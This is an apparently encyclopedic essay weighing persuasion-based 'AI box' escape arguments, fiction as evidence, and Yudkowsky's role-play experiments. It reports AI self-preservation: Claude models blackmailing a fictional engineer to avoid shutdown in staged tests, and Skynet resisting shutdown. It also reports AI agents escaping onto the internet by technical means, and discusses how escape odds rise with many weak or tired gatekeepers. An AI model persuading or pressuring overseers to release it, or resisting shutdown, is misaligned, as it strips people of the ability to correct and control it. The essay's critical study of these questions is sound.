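# Persuasion-Based Escape Scenarios and Reasoning About Unprecedented AI Capabilities

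## What the escape argument claims

A persuasion-based escape scenario is a story in which an AI gains freedom of action by convincing a person to grant it, rather than by breaking a technical barrier. The story is usually set in an "AI box", an isolated computer with narrow input and output channels, where developers could run a system they do not trust and still read its answers. The gatekeeper is the person who can release the system or widen its access. Since the 1990s, writers on AI risk have used the scenario to argue that a box offers little protection. They reason that a system that answers questions has to communicate with someone, and that a capable enough system could persuade that person to give it more freedom.

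The scenario belongs to a larger debate about loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, defines roughly as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with people able to regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. The report lists persuasion as one of seven capabilities relevant to such an outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung argues that it is feasible to build AI that could do so, that people will build it, that it will be misaligned (its goals will conflict with what its developers intended), and that it will try. None of these steps requires the AI to persuade a gatekeeper. It might instead break into other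 computers or start out with wide access, so someone who rejects the escape argument can still accept Dung's.

### Early statements

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave an early and much-quoted version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The engineer Eric Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or with rules, and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". In his thought experiment, you are confined to a house with a limited data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

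At that ratio, a year inside the house lasts about 32 seconds outside, so ten years of planning take a little over five minutes of the masters' time. The prisoner can prepare a message with enormous care but gets very few replies to learn from. The prisoner is also only faster than the masters, not cleverer. Vinge called this advantage "weak superhumanity" and thought that "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind, would be profoundly different and hard to describe. The masters follow advice that has release as a side effect and never decide to free the prisoner, which is closer to a trick than to persuasion.

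Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, stated the persuasion version in 2002, on a web page that opens with an imagined dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping the AI on sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmer. The other replies that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than a person, "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal." Yudkowsky called this a "very strong claim" and contrasted it with the claim of people who could not imagine how even a real transhuman AI would persuade them once they had made up their minds.

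To bring the two into contact, Yudkowsky devised a role-play, played the AI in two runs that year, and wrote rules for later ones. Under those rules, the gatekeeper must let the AI out voluntarily. The AI does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape, so Vinge's prisoner would not have won. The gatekeeper also has sole power to decide and the social right to do so. Yudkowsky noted that where security is lax, a real AI might persuade a night janitor with a cellphone, but he excluded that case as a different question.

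The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea part of a full account of AI takeover in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. They include social manipulation, which could help it escape human control and win support, and hacking, which could also help it escape. In the accompanying takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, escapes if necessary, and only later acts openly. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) reports that Bostrom also argued that even minimal communication channels cannot fully guarantee safety. This claim is more modest than Yudkowsky's, since a channel without guaranteed safety can still be safe nearly all the time.

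### Four premises

Put as an argument, the scenario needs four things to be true.

1. Aims: the system has aims that its overseers would reject, and that release would serve.
2. Channel: the system can talk to someone able to release it.
3. Persuasion: its persuasive ability exceeds that person's resistance.
4. Harm: release is enough for serious harm.

These premises differ in kind, and a distinction common in AI evaluation helps to sort them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The aims premise concerns propensity. The persuasion premise concerns capability, though it also depends on the person the system is talking to. The channel premise concerns neither, because people decide whom a system may talk to and what that person may grant. The harm premise concerns both the system's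 other capabilities and facts about the world outside the box. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar division for loss of control in general, which it says requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity.

A system could have the wrong aims and the necessary skill and still not try to escape. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which treats persuasion as a serious route to power for a rogue AI, concedes that some people are less persuadable than others and that an attempt on the wrong person could leak part of the plan. It adds that the AI might lower this risk by building trust first. The premise about aims therefore has to include a disposition to act on them despite that risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly describes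 propensity in terms of how often, and why, systems use abilities that undermine control.

Proponents usually support the aims premise with two of Bostrom's theses, which a reconstruction hosted at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out separately. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's cognitive abilities do not fix its final goals, so a highly intelligent system may not have goals we would like. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal. If both hold, a confined system could have a reason to escape even if it had no hostility toward anyone. But both theses are about goal-directed agents in general, and whether a particular AI has such aims is an empirical question.

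The channel premise was a design choice in the original story, but it can almost be taken for granted in most present deployments, because developers connect AI systems to large numbers of users, and often to the internet and to tools. Those users differ in how much access they could grant. A customer using a service chatbot can't grant it any, while an engineer who sets an agent's permissions on a cloud platform can grant a good deal, perhaps gradually and without thinking of it as letting something out.

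As for harm, Bostrom's superpower thesis, in the Karlsruhe reconstruction, is that a superintelligence could take control of any resource on earth at an early stage. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compared a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what follows if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. On that view, an AI could persuade its gatekeeper to release it and still be unable to do very much. The objection has less force if "serious harm" means a damaging incident rather than the end of human control.

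### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises, and they are not equally hard to establish.

- Possibility: an AI could escape by persuasion.
- Conditional: an AI would escape by persuasion if it were capable enough.
- Likelihood: an AI will probably escape by persuasion, in some stated period and under stated conditions.

If persuasive ability and resistance lie on one scale, the gatekeeper releases the system when the system's ability, *s*, exceeds the gatekeeper's resistance, *r*. The possibility claim requires only one system and one gatekeeper for which *s* > *r*, so a single documented case would prove it. A case in which a human persuaded a committed gatekeeper would also be some evidence, because it would show that some committed gatekeepers can be persuaded.

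The conditional claim requires much more. There must be some level *s*\* above which a system succeeds against any gatekeeper, so human resistance must have a ceiling that a system can exceed. Measuring how release rates change as systems improve, among resistant people as well as average ones, would provide evidence of a ceiling, but a single success does not. The claim also assumes that resistance can be measured on a single scale. A person may agree to a donation but refuse to release an AI however they are persuaded, in which case no single value of *r* describes them.

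For the likelihood claim, all four premises need probabilities. In symbols,

P(harm through persuasion) = P(aims) × P(channel | aims) × P(persuasion | aims, channel) × P(harm | aims, channel, persuasion),

where the bar means "given that" and the persuasion term covers both making the attempt and succeeding. With an invented value of 0.7 for each factor, the product is about 0.24. Four premises that each look more likely than not can therefore yield a conclusion that is probably false. The formula also shows what a persuasion experiment leaves open, since even a perfect one would fix only part of one factor.

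Writers often state the conditional claim as if it were a finding. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), an astronomy paper about the danger of alien messages that contain an AI, says current research indicates that "a sufficiently intelligent AI will be able to persuade or trick its human keepers", although no researcher had such an AI to study. The claim can sound certain because of the word "sufficiently", since any AI that failed would count as not intelligent enough. Citations can also make the claim look like a finding. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), when describing the view that an out-of-control superintelligence would be fatal, cites Yudkowsky's page in a footnote for the words "It would make you want to let it out." On that page, one of the two speakers in an imagined dialogue says this, and the other then denies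 it.

### Two senses of superhuman persuasion

The persuasion premise can also be confusing because an AI could persuade better than humans in two senses. Above-expert persuasion means changing minds more, on average, than skilled humans do on the same task. Near-irresistible persuasion means being able to get almost anyone to do almost anything, including things they firmly oppose. Even if machines beat the best humans by a wide margin, near-irresistible persuasion could be impossible for any system, because it depends on how far people can be persuaded rather than on how one persuader compares with another.

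An AI could be more persuasive than an expert human and still fail with most gatekeepers. Suppose a skilled human negotiator could talk 2 in 100 committed gatekeepers into a release, and an AI could manage 4. The AI would be twice as successful as the expert, but 96 gatekeepers would still refuse. No comparative benchmark, however high, resolves this problem. *Artificial Influence* (2023) raises concerns about systems "more persuasive than 99% of humans", mainly because of what they might do to public discourse, but a system could pass that mark and still fail to persuade a determined person. Bostrom's "super" is also comparative. In the reading-group summary, it means substantially exceeding the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, an extreme standard that still does not directly establish how far one stubborn listener will move.

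Yudkowsky's phrase about taking over a human mind describes near-irresistible persuasion, but most of the evidence people now bring to the debate is about above-expert persuasion. Jack Clark (2026) used the word "Superpersuasion" in the headline of *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. The issue reported that AI systems had out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations on policy questions and charitable giving. This result is important, but it is about average performance on those tasks. The researchers did not test near-irresistible persuasion, so a reader who has the text-only terminal in mind may think the result supports the escape argument more than it does.

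The persuasion premise requires only that the system's ability exceed the resistance of a particular person with the power to release it. Sceptics are right that nobody has demonstrated anything like irresistible persuasion, but this doesn't refute the argument. If the person is tired, sympathetic or poorly briefed, ordinary skill may be enough. The chance of success also rises with the number of people who can grant the access an AI wants. If there are 200 of them, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving way, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. Assuming independence favours the AI, since an early refusal may alert the others. Near-irresistible persuasion is therefore sufficient for the premise but not necessary, while above-expert persuasion is neither sufficient nor necessary. Whether the premise holds depends on who the gatekeepers are and what they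 can grant.

### Why the argument is hard to evaluate

There are no past cases of an AI escaping by persuading a gatekeeper. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and attacked outside systems in 2026 did so by technical means, so they are evidence about confinement in general but not much evidence about whether gatekeepers can be persuaded. The lack of cases is weak evidence against the argument, because on most accounts the systems it describes do not exist yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, still judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control.

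Defining the ability is also difficult. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This works for arithmetic, where a tester can set the sums. Applied to escape, it yields the true but uninformative claim that an AI able to persuade its gatekeeper would do so if it tried. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) warns that loose use of words like "intelligence" can produce tautological conclusions, and takes capability to mean what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. That is sensible, but a protocol needs a task that someone can run. Even then, a low score could reflect a lack of skill or a lack of inclination. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills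 but a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks.

Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the AI, which in the role-plays was a human. Yudkowsky's later account, *Shut up and do the impossible*, describes how his second opponent was sure that nothing Yudkowsky could say would work. Yudkowsky asked him whether he believed the same of a transhuman AI. A human's failure to persuade is weak evidence that such an AI would fail. In laboratory studies, the stand-in is a current model, and the person it talks to has no dangerous system to release. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies relevant to loss of control, covering models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence on persuasion "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies had high external validity, the degree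 to which findings carry over to real deployment. The reviewers think this may be unachievable for the most dangerous properties under responsible research practices. A fully realistic test of the escape argument would need a potentially dangerous system and a gatekeeper able to release it.

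## Skynet, WarGames and evidence drawn from fiction

People who discuss the risk of AI escape often refer to films because there are no real escapes to cite. The usual example is *The Terminator* (1984), in which Skynet, an American military computer network, starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer almost starts one because it is playing a game. Neither film is evidence that such events are likely, but researchers take ideas in both seriously for reasons unrelated to the films.

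### Why a story carries no frequency

Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* describes the error of treating events in an invented story as observations of the world. Few people who make this error think the story is true. As Yudkowsky puts it, "The movie is not believed, but it is available." They reason as though Skynet's war had happened on another planet much like Earth, and ask whether it could happen here too.

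A forecaster who is unsure what will happen can spread probability over several outcomes, but an author has to pick one, along with many details, and chooses what suits the plot. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody seems to make films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than human heroes repelling an army of robots, but less fun to watch. Correcting for the film industry's preference for heroes wouldn't turn a story into a forecast, because the author never estimated how often its events would occur.

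Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little a film can tell us:

new odds = old odds × P(film exists | such an AI is likely) / P(film exists | such an AI is unlikely).

If the studio would have made *The Terminator* whether or not a given claim about AI is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the film's existence doesn't change the odds of the claim. The ratio might be slightly above 1 if screenwriters follow expert opinion, but then the experts' reasons are the real evidence, and it is better to examine those directly.

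Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. In a discussion of whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who had the most advanced technology but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that no such person existed. The novel showed only how Vinge had chosen to portray him, which might or might not reflect Vinge's own forecast.

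Films also influence which possibilities people consider. Yudkowsky calls the question of whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits would pick out one possibility from about 10³⁰, and the first 98 would leave only four. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that nearly all the evidence is needed to justify considering the scenario at all. Someone who starts from the film has skipped that step. The AI box raises the same problem, because people who begin by debating whether the gatekeeper could resist have already assumed an isolated machine, a gatekeeper and an AI that wants to leave.

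### Availability and added detail

Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973) reports experiments with 877 participants on how people judge frequency and probability. People often judge by how easily examples come to mind. This generally works, since common things tend to be easier to recall, but it misleads when examples are easy to recall for some other reason. In one experiment, participants overestimated how many English words begin with K and underestimated how many have K as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter.

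The same thing happens with risks. *Availability*, another essay on Read the Sequences, recounts a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, and homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. One likely reason is that people hear more about murders. Those participants had real deaths to recall, but the international relations scholar Drezner points out in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that history offers very few examples of a new technology threatening the world, so people are just as likely to reach for fictional ones.

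A second effect is that added detail can make a claim seem more probable. The probability that two or more things are all true can never be higher than the probability of any one of them, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people regularly judge otherwise. They described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken, very bright and concerned with social justice. The great majority of participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two correctly.

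Some participants might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. A second experiment, whose participants were mostly professional analysts, avoids this problem. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. As Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one statement, so the first group had no reason to read theirs as "suspension but no invasion".

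Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman. On average, the students ranked it less likely that he "killed one of his employees" than that he did so to stop the employee from talking to the police. In escape stories, a good screenwriter explains why the AI wants to get out and why somebody helps it. The explanation makes the story more convincing, but it also adds conditions that have to be true.

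Suppose a screenwriter's escape story has five details: a company builds an AI in secret, the company keeps it on an isolated machine, one engineer is left in charge at night, the engineer connects it to the internet, and the AI takes over a military network. If each detail is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probabilities multiply, as they did for the four premises of the escape argument, and the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The fifth detail makes the story less likely, even though it may be the one that makes the story feel complete.

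But 17 per cent is the probability of this particular story, and an AI might escape in many other ways. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios rate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps above an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. Someone who has just watched the film could therefore overestimate the chance of its plot while underestimating the overall chance of losing control of an AI.

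### Skynet

The films give two accounts of Skynet's motives. In the first film, a resistance fighter says the defence network was "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", and came to see all people as a threat. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet's operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off. It then fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Matthew Yglesias quotes both passages in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* and regards them as a popular treatment of a real problem.

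In the Terminator films, Skynet attacks people because they could stop it, not because it hates them. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who reject the comparison with AI risk often object to a spontaneous malice that isn't in the films. Skynet's motive fits the thesis of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require hatred either, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Researchers derive that thesis from general reasoning about goals, so it doesn't depend on the films.

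The Skynet story is also realistic about how an AI could gain access to weapons. Skynet's makers connect it to the nuclear arsenal and take people out of the decision to launch, and the harm a real AI can do likewise depends on what people connect it to. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, adds that competition makes Skynet hard to avoid in the story, and that rivalry might do the same in a real arms race. But governments can refuse to hand over such decisions, and the technology magazine Stuff reports that US officials have said AI will never make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

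The speed of events is a more doubtful match for what researchers expect. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, becomes self-aware on 29 August and starts a war when its operators try to switch it off. skluug considers this fairly faithful to the fast takeover that Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe, but notes that other researchers expect different kinds of failure.

The rest of the Terminator story mostly serves the plot. Time travel puts the hero's mother in danger, and the assassin looks human so that an actor can play him. AISafety.info calls a killer robot in human form inefficient. A system does not need to be conscious to resist being switched off, so the moment when Skynet becomes self-aware, at 2:14 in the morning, mainly provides a good line of dialogue. The long war between people and machines requires the two sides to be fairly evenly matched, and skluug suggests that there would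 be no film if humans didn't stand a chance.

### The computer in *WarGames*

WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, begins with no wish to survive and no opinion of humanity. Its makers put it in charge of launching missiles after a drill in which many officers fail to turn their launch keys. A teenager who thinks he has found a games company's computer dials in, logs in with a forgotten password and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. Military commanders mistake the simulated Soviet attack on their screens for a real one. Even after they learn that the attack is simulated, WOPR keeps playing to win and searches for the codes that would launch real missiles.

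In WarGames, the danger comes from an objective that leaves out what its designers cared about. WOPR tries to win the game, but its objective doesn't require the game to remain a simulation. AISafety.info describes the same problem in much older stories, such as that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Researchers worry about this problem because it is hard to write down everything people want from a system, whether or not the system controls missiles.

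The officers in WarGames who would not turn their keys were a safeguard, but the military treated their reluctance as a fault and removed them from the launch process. An organisation could likewise remove the people who approve an AI's access if they seemed too slow or cautious. The teenage hacker, the password (the name of the designer's dead son) and the ending are there for the plot. In the ending, WOPR plays noughts and crosses against itself, concludes that nobody can win a nuclear war and stops, but there is no general reason to expect a system with the wrong objective to reach a humane conclusion in time.

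Neither film contains a persuasion-based escape. People give Skynet and WOPR access to weapons without being talked into it by either system, so the films would not support the persuasion premise even if they were treated as evidence. *Ex Machina* (2014) is much closer, because an AI confined in a remote house wins over a visitor who helps it get out. But the screenwriter decided how the visitor would respond, so his response is not evidence of how a real gatekeeper would behave.

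### What films are good for

Yglesias defends the comparison as a communication tool. Most people will never read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but many have seen *The Terminator*, which gives them a rough idea of the problem. He asks only that people make clear they mean the largely offscreen story of Skynet, not the android with the shotgun. He admits he isn't sure how much public awareness matters.

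An example that skluug takes from the philosopher Toby Ord may make a better case for fiction. People watched a comet hit Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and political support for asteroid preparedness grew at around the same time. It's hard to know how much the films contributed, but the estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth came from astronomy.

Fiction can also suggest hypotheses. Tversky and Kahneman warn about scenarios but accept that they can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability. A film can easily stimulate the imagination, but it can't establish feasibility or probability on its own, because a screenwriter can make an impossible step look easy. Military war games and written forecasts such as *AI 2027* are more disciplined, but they also need evidence from outside the story. *WEAPONIZED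 AI NARRATIVES* (2026), a preprint without peer review, treats science fiction as "speculative modelling" and compares its risk models with known weapon systems. This is a reasonable use of fiction, as long as the comparison determines which parts of the fiction are kept.

Basing worries about AI on the film has drawbacks. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives the example of Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Reynolds accepts that fictional scenarios can help analysts break out of fixed ways of thinking, but he worries that talk of Terminators draws attention away from the data analysis and targeting software that armed forces already use, and encourages a race to build more advanced weapons.

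The opposite mistake is to dismiss a claim because it sounds like a film. Yglesias cites a BBC article in which a researcher at Facebook said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "The reality is, that's not going to happen." The article's main reason was that AI systems at the time did narrow tasks such as playing board games, but that is weak evidence about more general systems built later. A film's existence is no more evidence against a scenario than for it. skluug suspects that many experts deny that their concerns resemble *The Terminator* because they find its plot silly and don't want to sound silly too.

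A claim's resemblance to fiction is still a good reason to ask where the claim came from. If someone's account of AI risk includes an army of humanoid robots, the robots probably came from a film. A reader can then check whether any argument remains without them.

### Whether films change opinions

Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films (quoted by the Estonian security think tank ICDS, 2018). Survey researchers have tested parts of this idea.

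In an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe an experiment in which they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to people's attitudes, and asking half the sample about the films first, to bring science fiction to mind, made no significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers.

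The researchers did not decide who watched the films, so the link with viewing could have other causes. People who already worry about machines may like such films more. The researchers did randomize the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction among devoted viewers is better evidence of an effect. The label's lack of effect is consistent with an earlier survey that Carpenter described on the blog *Duck of Minerva*, in which support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether the question used the words "killer robots".

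Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) to test whether pictures affect support for AI in general. Some people saw Skynet's logo with a Terminator robot and Ultron, a hostile AI from the Marvel films, while others saw household assistants, friendly robots or no picture. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they had a small one in combination with text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.22 among people who saw the film villains with a sentence about AI's dangers, and 2.70 among people who saw Alexa and Siri with a sentence about its benefits. These two groups saw different text as well as different pictures, so the gap can't be attributed to the pictures alone.

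These experiments make it hard to argue that public concern is mainly a product of *The Terminator*. Both relied on a brief reminder, though, and most participants had probably encountered hostile AIs in fiction many times before. The researchers also measured support and opposition rather than probability estimates, so their results don't show whether films make an AI takeover seem more likely. People may have other reasons for their views on autonomous weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes experiments in the United States which suggest that support depends on the context in which armed forces would use them.

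### Stories as training data

Films and novels might affect AI systems as well as people. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, including stories about hostile AI and discussions of whether AI will turn hostile. A model might learn from this text how AIs behave and behave that way itself, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion parameters), varying only the text about AI. They gave each version thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios matched documents the researchers had written for training, and others were new. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each version chose the misaligned action.

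| Text about AI in training | Matching scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Training text about AI clearly affected models' choices, but the evidence about hostile AI is mixed. Removing most discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices in both sets of scenarios. Adding documents about misaligned AI increased them only a little, and only in the scenarios that matched the documents. After the further training developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model trained with those extra documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The added documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction, so the experiment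 can't separate the effect of stories from that of safety research. The models were also choosing between two written options, which may not predict how they would act.

In staged tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They then trained models on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail, and misbehaviour fell. Training on a larger collection of such stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how the model should behave), reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

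This shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, and they did not test this by retraining it without such stories. They also nearly eliminated the misbehaviour with a small set of conversations in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, but that does not show that a lack of such conversations on the internet had caused the blackmail. A less careful press report in The Next Web (2026) said that Claude "did what the stories said it would do".

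If later experiments show that stories about hostile AI make models more hostile, fiction would be one cause of the behaviour. Researchers would still have to measure how often models misbehave, because that also depends on the rest of their training and on how people use them. The finding would bear mainly on the escape argument's premise about aims, since a model could pick up Skynet's motives from a script and still be bad at persuading a gatekeeper.

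## The AI-box role-play experiments

In an AI-box experiment, one person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper. The gatekeeper is a real person making a real choice, unlike the fictional visitor in *Ex Machina*, so the result is an observation of actual human behavior, although the AI is only a person pretending to be one.

### How the game works

Yudkowsky set out the rules on the 2002 web page that introduced the experiment. The players talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep talking for that long but can resist in any way, including by flat refusal, bad logic or dropping out of character. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, so promising to pay the gatekeeper afterwards breaks the rules. Inside the game, the AI player has a lot of freedom. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player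 can declare that the cure has arrived and works, though the gatekeeper doesn't have to care. The gatekeeper has the final say in any dispute about the rules.

Afterwards the players publish only the outcome, unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky (2002) argued in a mailing-list post, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that an AI player cannot cheat alone, because no release counts until the gatekeeper announces it. In another post, Yudkowsky explained that the exchange is kept secret because people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing that they couldn't be persuaded.

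Hindsight of that kind is a real problem, but avoiding it through secrecy leaves outsiders unable to check whether the players kept to the rules or what changed the gatekeeper's mind. An independent judge could have read the conversation in confidence and reported on both.

### The five games

Yudkowsky played the AI in both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and both released him. He would have paid them for holding out, but only $10 to Russell and $20 to McFadzean. The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game, but he reports that he had followed the AI player's part of them in both. The minimum is only how long the gatekeeper has to listen, and Yudkowsky put the second game at about four hours, longer than people tend to assume.

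Yudkowsky then played three more games for much more money. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, he recalls that people began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into letting the AI out. The essay gives $5,000 as an example but doesn't list the stakes of each game. He won the first of the three, lost the next two and then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

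Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who proposed to keep a transhuman AI in a box and who said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them to let it out. He thought the later opponents were mostly curious and not sincerely convinced that such an AI couldn't persuade them.

### What a release proves

Five games are plenty for an existence proof, which needs only one case to show that something can happen and doesn't show how often it does. Some people had claimed that nobody could talk them out of a firm decision, and one genuine release by such a person shows that this confidence is not always justified. Someone who says "I would have refused" may be right, but Russell and McFadzean had presumably expected to refuse too.

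How much the experiments prove depends on how firm the gatekeepers were. The programmer Hal Finney raised this on the mailing list the day after Yudkowsky posted the rules there. Finney (2002), also in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, was impressed by the releases but wondered what the gatekeepers thought would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI confined at all. If they had no clear answer, the games show only that a person can persuade someone who says they are committed to refusing. Finney suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and offer reasons for refusing. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page.

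The games don't support the stronger conclusion that gatekeepers in general will let the AI out. Yudkowsky once wrote that objections about the design of the box would be moot if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans "cannot keep the AI in the box". Two releases were not enough to demonstrate that, and two later gatekeepers kept him in. On his own page, he more cautiously calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

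### Why three out of five is not a rate

Three releases in five games is 60 per cent, but a sample of five leaves the underlying rate almost unknown. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to about 95 per cent. It excludes lower rates because three or more releases in five games would then happen less than about one time in 40, and higher rates because three or fewer would be just as rare.

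Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that every game had the same chance of a release and that the number of games was fixed in advance. Yudkowsky chose his opponents from volunteers, the kind of opponent changed halfway through, and he stopped because he was losing. The five games also had only one AI player, so they don't show how another player would do.

Gatekeepers may be more likely to hold out when serious money is involved, but these five games are too few to show it. Both low-stakes games ended in release, compared with one of the three high-stakes games. If the stakes made no difference and the three releases fell at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would end in release 30 per cent of the time. The opponents' beliefs also changed along with the stakes, so even a clear difference could have come from either change.

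Other people have played since, and some have published accounts, such as *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Adding these accounts to the count wouldn't help much, because without a list of all games played, nobody knows how many uneventful refusals went unreported.

### From a human to a superintelligence

Many people take the releases as evidence about AI because they reason that if a human can persuade a gatekeeper, a superintelligence can too. Finney reasoned this way when he wrote that a superintelligence "should be far more able to convince people". In the notation used earlier, a release means that the human player's ability exceeded the gatekeeper's resistance, *r*. If the superintelligence's ability is at least as great as the human's, it also exceeds *r*.

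The argument is valid only if *r* stays the same when the AI replaces the human playing it, and there is good reason to think it wouldn't. The gatekeeper in the game knows that the other player is a harmless person at a keyboard. A real gatekeeper would be dealing with something that colleagues had locked up because they didn't trust it, and might discount everything it wrote. The same message that worked for Yudkowsky could therefore fail for a superintelligence.

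The reply is that a real AI would also have advantages that the rules deny to the human player. It could offer a cure that actually worked, while Yudkowsky could only offer a pretend one, and it might have months rather than an evening. So it is reasonable to think that a superintelligence would do better overall, but this is now a judgement about which differences matter more, no longer a deduction from the games. The argument also doesn't show that a superintelligence would have persuaded the two gatekeepers who refused. That depends on whether persuasion has an upper limit, which can't be settled by five games with a human playing the AI.

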